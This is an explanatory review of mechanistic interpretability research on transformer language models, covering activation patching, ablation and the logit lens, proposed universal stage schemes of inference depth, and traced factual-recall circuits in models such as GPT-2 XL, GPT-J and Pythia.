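# Task-specific circuits and universal stages of inference in language models

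## Layers, circuits and patching: how a computation is assigned a depth

Large language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers and then output a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, and many models with a few billion parameters have around 30. Training sets the weights in every layer, so engineers don't decide what each layer should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the layers do after training.

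Some researchers propose a stage scheme, a fixed sequence of functional stages that every text passes through. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages, from assembling word-pieces in the first layers to sharpening the prediction in the last. Others take a single behaviour, such as naming the city a landmark stands in, and trace which parts of the model produce it. Comparing the two bodies of work requires a way to say where in a model a computation happens, which takes some care.

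### What a layer does

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

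A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies some transformed part of the vector at one position into the vector at another. In models that predict the next token, a position can receive information only from itself and from positions before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position and has no access to the others. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector *h* at position *i* after layer *l* is

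$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the last token by an output matrix (also known as the unembedding matrix). The product is one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits to probabilities. Only the last token's vector enters the prediction of the next token. Information about the Colosseum that sits at the position of the word "Colosseum" therefore has no effect on the answer until attention has carried it, in one hop or several, to the end of the prompt.

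At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Deleting a layer from the middle of the stack removes one term from this sum, but the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape. If the next layer didn't use the missing term, its output hardly changes. Swapping two neighbouring layers disrupts the computation less, because both outputs still end up in the sum and only one of the two layers has to work without the other's contribution.

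Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and in some models so was swapping the last two, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. They suggest that the residual design is part of the reason. A step's layer number is therefore less informative than it looks. If one step needs the output of another, the two must come in that order, but steps that don't depend on each other could sit almost anywhere, and training may have put them at different layers in different models.

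### Circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They identify a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that works out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the model's heads.

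Researchers usually test whether a subgraph is responsible for a task by checking whether it can perform the task alone about as well as the whole model, which does not establish that no other subgraph could. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this on a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges but were largely interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Two studies that find different edges for the same task may therefore have found the same mechanism. Claims about depth need similar caution, since a published circuit gives the layers of one sufficient route, and there may be others.

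### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Most claims about where in a model a step happens rest on activation patching, which means replacing an internal vector with the corresponding one from a different prompt and observing how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is Rome, and "The Louvre is in", whose answer is Paris.

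1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal vectors at every layer and token position.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the vector with the saved one from the Louvre run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the two logits again, and repeat for every other layer and position.

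The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that results are comparable across prompts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Louvre}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

As an illustration, suppose the difference is +5 in the Louvre run and −5 in the Colosseum run. If a patch raises the Colosseum run's difference to +2.5, it has covered 7.5 of the 10 points between the runs, so it scores 0.75. A score of 0 means that the patch left the difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it raised the difference to its value in the Louvre run.

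Plotting the scores with layers along one axis and token positions along the other gives a heat map. For this pair, and assuming that each landmark's name is a single token, an idealised map of the residual stream would look like this:

| Position | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum / Louvre | near 1 | falling | near 0 |
| is | near 0 | small | near 0 |
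| in (last token) | near 0 | rising | near 1 |

The setup fixes the values of some of these cells in advance. The row for "The" is zero because that token comes before the landmark, so its vectors are identical in both runs. Before the first layer, only the landmark's vector differs between the runs, so copying it must produce the whole effect. After the last layer, only the vector at the last token, "in", can matter. The experiment is needed to find the depth at which the effect moves from the landmark to the last token. Meng and colleagues, averaging over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (48 layers), found the strongest effect at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the layers, and another strong effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift from subject to final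 token in a newer model, OLMo-2-13B, on sentences where the model has to repeat who saw whom.

A high patching score in the residual stream shows that the information is present at that layer, but the layer may not have computed it, because the copied vector includes the outputs of all earlier layers. To find the component that computed it, researchers patch the outputs of MLPs and individual attention heads separately. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this to study how models count characters.

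The two prompts must also line up token by token. If the tokenizer splits one landmark into three pieces and the other into two, "is" and "in" fall at different positions in the two prompts, and copying position by position no longer matches each word with its counterpart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length.

The result of patching also depends on its direction. When researchers copy a vector from the run that gives the right answer into the other run, a high score means that the vector was sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the opposite way tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring components one at a time identifies only the neuron, because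 neither the head's output nor the word "Peace" is enough alone. Breaking components one at a time identifies the head and both word embeddings too. A researcher who only restored components would therefore miss the first-layer step.

### The comparison prompt decides what gets located

Patching can reveal only the parts of the model that treat the two prompts differently, so it misses any processing the prompts share, even if the answer depends on it. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where the model processes the landmark and recalls its city. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two other comparisons for the same fact. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the other prompt locates where the model represents the language of the text, possibly without detecting the recall of the fact at all. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of"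 locates where the model chooses the attribute. Because these prompts differ near the end, the first effects appear at "city" and "country" and not at the landmark. There is no reason to expect the three comparisons to give the same depths.

Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of the subject, rather than using a comparison prompt, and then restored clean vectors one at a time. Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis of the MLPs in GPT-2 XL with both methods, and the peak at the early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with another real subject swapped in. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend swapping real names where possible. The results also depend on the metric. With swapped names, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by the probability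 of the answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference.

Many published maps come from patching several layers together. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) restores ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time, so each point on the map's layer axis marks the centre of a ten-layer window. Zhang and Nanda found that patching layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of patching the same layers singly. A sharp peak in a windowed map is evidence about a region of the stack, but only weak evidence about any one layer.

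### Ablation and the logit lens

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. The simplest form sets the component's output to zero, which for a layer is the same as deleting it. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the average output as a constant, so they substitute the component's average over a set of similar sentences. Ablation is less specific than patching because it disturbs everything the component does for the prompt, including its part in handling English or in marking the text as a statement about places. It can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual heads fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

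The logit lens involves no intervention. It takes the stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The result is a ranking of next tokens at every depth, which shows the layer where "Rome" first ranks highest. The writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on other models. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their tuned lens first passes the vector through a small transformation, learned separately for each layer, that corrects for differences in how early and late layers encode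 the same thing. Both lenses give the depth at which an answer becomes readable in the output vocabulary, but the model may have computed the answer some layers earlier in a form the lens cannot decode.

### Relative depth, and at which token

Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers, allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers. Counting from 1, layer 16 of the 32 layers in Pythia 6.9B is at relative depth 16/32 = 0.50, and layer 20 of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B is at 20/28 ≈ 0.71. The Llama layer at relative depth 0.50 is layer 14, six layers before layer 20.

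Some authors number layers from 0 and others from 1, which changes a layer's relative depth by 3 percentage points in a 32-layer model and 8 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues count from 0, so their head "9.9" is in the tenth of twelve layers. Dividing by the number of layers also assumes that a model with more layers spreads the same steps over proportionally more of them. This assumption would fail for a step that takes about three layers in every model.

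Even a correct relative depth is incomplete without a token position. In the idealised map above, at a depth of 0.3 the vector at the landmark may already hold what the model needs to answer, while the vector at "in" holds nothing about the landmark yet, so "at 0.3 the model has the fact" would be true only at the landmark. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ignoring position in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. When scores are summed across positions, an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can score nearly zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On the gift-giving task in GPT-2 small, letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data.

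Stage schemes average over positions almost by construction. Lad and colleagues derive theirs mainly from statistics over a million tokens of random text, and they warn that it "reflects aggregate trends" from which individual tokens may depart. Circuits have the opposite limitation, since a patching result holds for the kind of prompt that produced it and doesn't support claims about other text. Each circuit's steps could follow the scheme's order and occur at its depths. But an orderly average could also arise from tasks that are computed at quite different depths, because averaging over a million tokens would hide the differences. The question is whether all tasks share the same stages or each computation has its own.

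## The general stage schemes and what they predict

Testing whether all tasks share the same stages requires a scheme that specifies what each stage does and where in the stack it occurs. Lad and colleagues divide the stack into four stages, mostly by tracking how the prediction forms. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three, by how much information passes between tokens. Other proposals separate an early guess from its later refinement. Proposals for multilingual models separate language-specific layers at both ends from shared layers in the middle.

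### Four stages from tokens to prediction

Lad and colleagues first published their scheme in June 2024, with results on the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families. A revision a year later added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, for a total of 16 models with 12 to 48 layers. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the measurements use a million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The main experiments that delete or swap layers cover only the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models.

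The first stage is detokenization, in which the early layers gather the tokens of a word such as "circumnavigate" into one vector at the word's last token. If so, early layers should attend mostly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the share of each token's attention that goes to the few tokens just before it (the previous five in their main plot) and found that it is highest in the early layers and falls with depth. To look for heads that combine the tokens of a word, they also built 16-token sequences in which the last four tokens formed a single word, and comparison sequences in which they did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first, and it showed no such pattern on the comparison sequences.

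The other evidence for this stage is that deleting the first layer makes the model spread its probability thinly over the vocabulary. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding table. But a model could need its first layer for reasons unrelated to joining pieces of words, so this result is weaker evidence for detokenization than it looks.

During feature engineering, which lasts until about the middle of the stack, the model adds information about meaning to each vector but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. In their main experiment, Lad and colleagues used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" after a robbery. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only the vectors at that layer, to tell whether the word means the same in both sentences. The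 probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Even at the peak, it was below about 65% in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. At the same layers, the logit lens still gave a very spread-out distribution, so the information the probe used had not yet become a prediction.

Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint, when that distribution begins to narrow and approach the final output. Lad and colleagues attribute the change to prediction neurons, MLP units that each raise the probability of a small set of tokens. They find these neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives the amount by which the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. Most neurons have only small values, but a prediction neuron has a few large positive ones and a suppression neuron has a few large negative ones. Formally,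 the distribution of values must have heavy tails, with a positive skew for prediction neurons and a negative skew for suppression neurons. Across the 16 models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and become more common until about 85% of the depth.

To check that these neurons work together, they trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on several prediction neurons beat the probe on any single neuron, and sometimes the model's own top prediction, which supports the idea that the neurons act as an ensemble. The depth profile is harder to interpret because they classified neurons using only the weights, so the profile is the same for every prompt. It shows which layers can promote particular tokens, but not whether a particular prompt relies on the neurons at 60% of the depth or on those at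 85%.

In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them, yet the prediction keeps converging, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, residual sharpening, in which the model removes features that no longer help the prediction. MLP outputs are also largest near the end in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half gave a more confident final distribution, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

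Joshi et al. (2025) found a related phase in several open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After the models had settled on an answer, the upper layers kept adjusting its probability. This supports a distinct final stage, but adjusting confidence is broader than sharpening, which only raises it. The 2025 conference version of the four-stage paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the final stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis.

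Lad and colleagues caution that "stage boundaries are approximate" and that several stages may occur within a single layer. They also give a caveat about individual tokens, which was more specific in the 2024 version, where they described tokens involved in factual recall as likely to follow "more individualized dynamics".

The scheme has become less definite about the roles of attention and MLPs. The 2024 version compared the size of the attention output with the size of the MLP output at each layer. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises that version as attention-heavy computation during feature engineering, followed by MLP-heavy computation during prediction ensembling. The revision drops the ratio and instead lists attention-heavy computation as a sign of detokenization. Its later stages still depend on MLP neurons, so it still broadly predicts attention first and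 MLPs later, but it leaves open the depth at which the shift occurs.

### Three phases of mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues started from two oddities of the middle layers. First, most attention heads there put much of their weight on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no content that many models receive at the start of every text. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Second, at the same layers, the vectors of a prompt, taken together, become nearly one-dimensional.

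To measure this, they stack the vectors of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix *X* and compute its singular values σ, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its main directions. The share of each direction, and the entropy of those shares, are

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

*H* is high when the vectors spread over many directions and zero when they all lie along one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute both the fall in *H* and the sinks to an MLP that, at some layer, makes the BOS vector 1,000 to 10,000 times longer.

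The effect on *H* follows from a short argument. Let *M* be the squared length of the BOS vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖*Xv*‖² over all vectors *v* of length one. Choosing *v* along the BOS vector already gives *M* + α*R*, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with BOS. Since the squared singular values add up to *M* + *R*,

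$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If *M* is 99 times *R*, at least 99% of the total lies along one direction, whatever the other tokens are.

An ablation supports the causal claim. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS vector in Llama 3 8B, *H* stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 as it normally does, and the sinks disappeared at every depth. Other models show exceptions, including sinks that persist after the compression is gone. The result also suggests another reason why deleting the first layer is so harmful. In Pythia 410M, which Lad and colleagues also tested, the first layer is one of those that lengthen the BOS vector, so deleting it may remove something that many later layers rely on, whatever the prompt.

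The growth of the BOS vector and the later growth of the other vectors mark the boundaries between phases. Mixing covers up to the first 20% of the depth. It is measured by the mixing score, the average entropy of the attention weights at each token, which is high when tokens spread their attention over many earlier ones. The score starts at 0.7 or above and drops to 0.3–0.4 once the BOS vector has grown. Compression lasts from 20% to 85% of the depth, with a low *H* and a high sink rate (the share of heads that put on average at least 30% of their attention on BOS). In refinement, from 85% onwards, the other vectors have grown enough that BOS no longer dominates, *H* rises again, and many heads switch to sharp patterns, such as attending only to the current token or the previous one.

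Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured *H*, the sink rate and the length of the BOS vector in six models on 7,500 school maths problems, and got similar curves on code, web prose and harder maths. For models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, they used a single prompt. Within a model, the layer at which the BOS vector grows does not depend on the input. In Pythia 410M, it is always the sixth of 24 layers (layer 5, counting from 0), a relative depth of 0.25. The prompt affects how strong the sinks are in the middle layers but barely affects early mixing.

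The percentages fit less closely across models. Mixing lasts for one layer in some models and about a fifth of the layers in others. In Llama 3 8B, the BOS vector is very long at almost every layer. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start long, and those other than BOS then become shorter. Bloom 1.7B returns to mixing at the end. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-type models can also mix strongly in the middle layers.

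By the inequality above, one token can make *H* fall almost to zero while the vectors at the actual words remain as varied as before, so the word "compression" can be misleading. Kowshik and Loftus describe a study by Emily Cheng and colleagues that estimated the number of dimensions in which the representations vary. This number peaked in the middle layers of all five models tested, but the peak vanished on random text. So the vectors for meaningful text may well be richest in the middle layers.

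The three-phase account also predicts that the best depth for reading a model depends on the purpose. Linear probes that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions were most accurate at 25–75% of the depth. Logit-lens accuracy on the same questions stayed flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose until the end. Two studies may therefore place "the answer" at different depths because they used different methods.

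### Where the two schemes agree and conflict

The table sets out both schemes in the form in which a traced circuit can test them.

| Scheme | Stage | Relative depth | What happens | Main component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | Detokenization | First layers, no figure given | Pieces join into words and names | Attention |
| | Feature engineering | Up to about 0.5 | Vectors gain information about meaning | Attention in the 2024 version, open in the revision |
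| | Prediction ensembling | About 0.5 to 0.9 | Features become candidate next tokens | MLP |
| | Residual sharpening | About 0.9 to 1 | Unneeded candidates lose probability | MLP |
| Three phases | Mixing | 0 to 0.2 | Tokens gather broad context | Attention |
| | Compression | 0.2 to 0.85 | Little passes between tokens | MLP, with most heads idle |
| | Refinement | 0.85 to 1 | Vectors gain token-specific detail | Sharp attention heads and MLP |

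Both schemes begin with layers where attention gathers context, and both treat the last 10–15% of layers as separate. Only the four-stage scheme puts a boundary at the midpoint, but this disagreement is more about what should count as a stage than about the data. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also see a change at 40–60% of the depth, where the logit lens begins to give the right answers and the content vectors begin to lengthen. They don't call it a phase boundary because the BOS vector neither appears nor fades there.

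The schemes also differ on attention. In the four-stage scheme, attention is most local at the start and becomes less so with depth, while in the three-phase scheme it is broad at the start and sharply local at the end. Both descriptions can fit the early layers, since a head that spreads its weight evenly over the previous ten tokens is local by one measure and broad by the other. The late layers are harder to reconcile. If many late heads attend to the previous token again, the share of attention on nearby tokens should rise near the end, whereas Lad and colleagues report that attention becomes progressively less local. Their average over all the heads in a layer could hide a few sharply local heads, but neither paper tests this.

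The most useful difference for studying circuits is in what the schemes predict about the middle layers. In the three-phase scheme, most movement of information between tokens stops at a relative depth of around 0.2 and resumes selectively near the end. Heads at 0.5 that carry a task's essential information between tokens would therefore be evidence against the three-phase scheme but not the four-stage one. They wouldn't necessarily contradict it, though, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe middle-layer heads as often inert but active on specific prompts.

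In *SHISHULM*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2025) applied the idea of attention first and MLPs later by training models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters with no attention in the top layers. Models that kept about two thirds of the attention layers, with a few extra MLPs to make up the parameter count, did about as well as ordinary ones. The largest reached a perplexity of 10.54, against 10.67 for its ordinary counterpart (lower is better). The smaller models did worse once fewer than about half of the attention layers remained. These results show that a small model can learn to do without attention at the top, but an ordinary model may still use its late attention because its training did not require that work to happen elsewhere.

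### Three questions for every traced computation

A traced circuit gives a list of steps, each with a layer, a token position and a component. Three questions set such a list against the schemes:

1. Order: do the steps come in the order the scheme gives?
2. Relative depth: does each step fall in the range the scheme gives for its stage?
3. Component: does attention do the early steps and do MLPs do the later ones?

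All three depend on which stage a step belongs to. Researchers have to decide that from what the step does, before looking at its layer, or any result will fit. In the Colosseum prompt, joining the pieces of the landmark's name is detokenization, adding to its vector that it stands in Rome is feature engineering, raising the logit of "Rome" at the last token is prediction ensembling, and lowering the logits of rival cities is residual sharpening. Moving the city from the landmark to the last token has no stage of its own. In the four-stage scheme, it fits most naturally between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, near the midpoint. In the three-phase scheme, it fits best at either end, where attention is active.

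Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that larger models spread the same steps over more layers. Kumar and Srinivasan cite some support for this from a comparison of models of different sizes, in which layers at similar relative depths matched best. A ten-layer patching window in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL blurs a position by about 0.1 in each direction, so a step within 0.1 of its predicted range is a fair match. In a 32-layer model, counting from 1, the four-stage scheme puts feature engineering in layers up to 16 and prediction ensembling in layers 17 to about 28. The three-phase scheme puts compression in layers 7 to 27. The margin extends these ranges by about three layers on each side.

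### What would count against a universal scheme

If a circuit's steps follow the order a stage scheme predicts, that is only weak evidence for the scheme, because the computation forces much of that order. A model can't use the name "Colosseum" before it has joined the pieces, and the prediction has to come last because the last layer produces it. Order is more informative when the task could be done in a different order. For example, it would count against the four-stage scheme if a model promoted candidate answers at the last token well before it had built the features that decide between them, and then corrected the choice.

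The sharpest test is to compare the depths at which two tasks finish the same step in one model. If one task finished building its features at depth 0.3 and another at 0.8, the gap would be far wider than the margin, and no single boundary between features and prediction could fit both. Comparing tasks across models is a weaker test, because the gap could come from differences between the models, which already vary in the length of mixing. A gap within one model would also mean that the BOS vector does not set the timing of the steps, since it grows at a fixed layer whatever the task.

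Some depth predictions are so wide that a match is weak evidence. Compression covers 65% of the stack, or 85% with the margin, so even a step placed at random would usually land inside it. Refinement covers 15% of the stack, or 25% with the margin, so a refinement step that lands there is better evidence.

The schemes' predictions about components would fail most clearly if MLPs did the early steps and attention did the late ones in several models, with patching results for each component separately. A single late attention head wouldn't be enough, because neither scheme rules one out. Showing that both components contribute at every layer wouldn't settle anything either, because that is true of almost any circuit. The test has to compare the sizes of their effects at each step.

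A scheme also cannot be tested if its stages are allowed to move. In tabular foundation models (transformers that make predictions from tables of data), *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports blocks of similar layers, which suggest stages. It argues that these stages fall at different places from those in language models, can overlap, and sometimes need new names. This may accurately describe those models, and it supports the claim that transformers divide their work by depth, but it does not support any particular sequence of stages. If stages could vary as freely between tasks, a universal scheme would predict nothing more than a separate layout for each computation would.

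*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) lets tasks differ in a more disciplined way. It keeps three stages fixed and proposes that tasks differ in which stage limits performance, so no layer is the most important for every task. A logic puzzle and a question about word meaning could then depend most on different layers while going through the same stages. Refuting a universal scheme therefore requires evidence that the same kind of step happens at different depths in different tasks, not just that different layers matter most.

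## Factual recall: enrichment at the subject, extraction at the last token

In factual recall, a language model completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the correct answer, "German". Researchers call "Angela Merkel" the subject, "mother tongue" the relation, and "German" the attribute. The subject and the relation are at different tokens, and the model predicts the attribute at the last token, "is". Attention therefore has to bring information about the subject and the relation to "is", and some component has to turn it into "German". Several groups have located these steps, so factual recall is a good first test of the stage schemes.

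### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues call their version of activation patching, with noise in place of a comparison prompt, causal tracing. On the Merkel prompt, it would mean adding noise to the embeddings of "Angela" and "Merkel" and then restoring one saved vector at a time. The effect of a restored vector is the probability it gives back to the right answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{German}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{German})$$

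Across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the normal run and 8.47% in the noisy run, leaving about 18.5 percentage points to recover. The table gives the largest average effects, with layers counted from 0.

| What they restored | Token | Layer | Relative depth | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last of the subject | 15 | 0.33 | 8.7 |
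| Ten layers of MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Centred on 17 | 0.38 | 6.6 |
| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last of the subject | n/a | n/a | 1.6 |
| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 0.69 | 8.0 |

Restoring a single vector at "Merkel", a third of the way through the model, recovers nearly half of what the noise destroyed. Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs in blocks of ten layers because restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, which suggests that the information builds up over many layers. The MLP block covers relative depths 0.29 to 0.48, and the attention block at the last token covers 0.60 to 0.79.

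They also tested whether the MLPs at the subject compute information or only pass it on. They restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention the same way did not cause this loss. This probably means that a low-layer vector identifies Merkel, and the MLPs above it add facts about her.

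Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact, so enrichment would occur across a range of depths rather than at one fixed layer. Consistent with this, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that changing weights outside the layers that tracing identifies can also change a fact. This result also makes tracing a weaker guide to where a model stores a fact.

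The last token of the subject is also not always the decisive one. When the model recalled the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive MLP computation took place at "Windows", and when it recalled the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" didn't matter. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the subject for another real name, instead of adding noise to it, gives a much lower peak at the middle MLPs, so the role of these MLPs needs support from experiments that don't use noise.

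### Three steps from the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, provide some of that support. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model answers correctly. Their account of the Merkel prompt would have three steps:

1. Subject enrichment: MLPs in the early layers load facts about Merkel into the vector at "Merkel".
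2. Relation propagation: attention carries the information that the prompt asks for a mother tongue to "is".
3. Attribute extraction: attention heads in the upper layers, working at "is", read "German" out of the enriched vector at "Merkel".

To find when information reaches the last token, they blocked that token's attention to chosen positions. A softmax function turns attention scores into weights, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. The last token then can't read from that position at that layer. Blocking a single layer is unreliable because the information may cross at a neighbouring one, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

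Blocking the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and the largest drop came at earlier layers. Blocking the relation tokens at only one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL had no clear effect, which suggests that information about the relation arrives over several layers.

Part of these drops is unrelated to factual recall. Blocking attention to the first token of the prompt causes a drop whatever that token is, which is consistent with the token serving as an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. Both models still showed two separate peaks.

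"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measures enrichment by multiplying the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the percentage of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The attributes rate rises with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

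Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Like the results of Meng and colleagues, this points to the MLPs, though it places enrichment somewhat earlier. The attributes rate is an imperfect measure because the model may not use the related words in the vector to answer.

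A patching experiment addresses that objection. Geva and colleagues took the subject's vectors from early layers (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20, where 0 is the embedding) and fed them to the attention parts of later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. They then counted extraction events, in which the top token of an attention output at the last position is the model's final answer. Early subject vectors reduced the share of prompts with such an event by up to 50%. Early vectors for the other tokens reduced it less, so the vectors for the relation words are usable after very few layers.

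Without any patching, attention produced at least one extraction event on 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLPs did so on 31.3% and 41%, respectively. In GPT-2 XL, attention had already extracted the answer at a lower layer in 17.4% of the MLP cases. The right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before extraction, so attention does not simply copy the top item from that vector.

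The heads whose weights directly link a subject to its attribute (such as "iPod" to "Apple") lie mostly in layers 24–45 of GPT-2 XL (counting from 1), at relative depths 0.50 to 0.94. A separate analysis, which measured how sensitive the answer is to each vector, found that the subject tokens stop mattering about two thirds of the way up, around layer 32 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 in GPT-J. This agrees well with the late attention site in causal tracing.

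### What each component adds to the answer

The third step sounds like a lookup, in which the last token asks for a mother tongue and receives "German". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found something less selective in Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model. They split each head's direct contribution to the answer's logit by the token it came from, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Four kinds of contribution appeared:

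- Subject heads read from the subject and raise its attributes, often including irrelevant ones. One still promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs at the last token also raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

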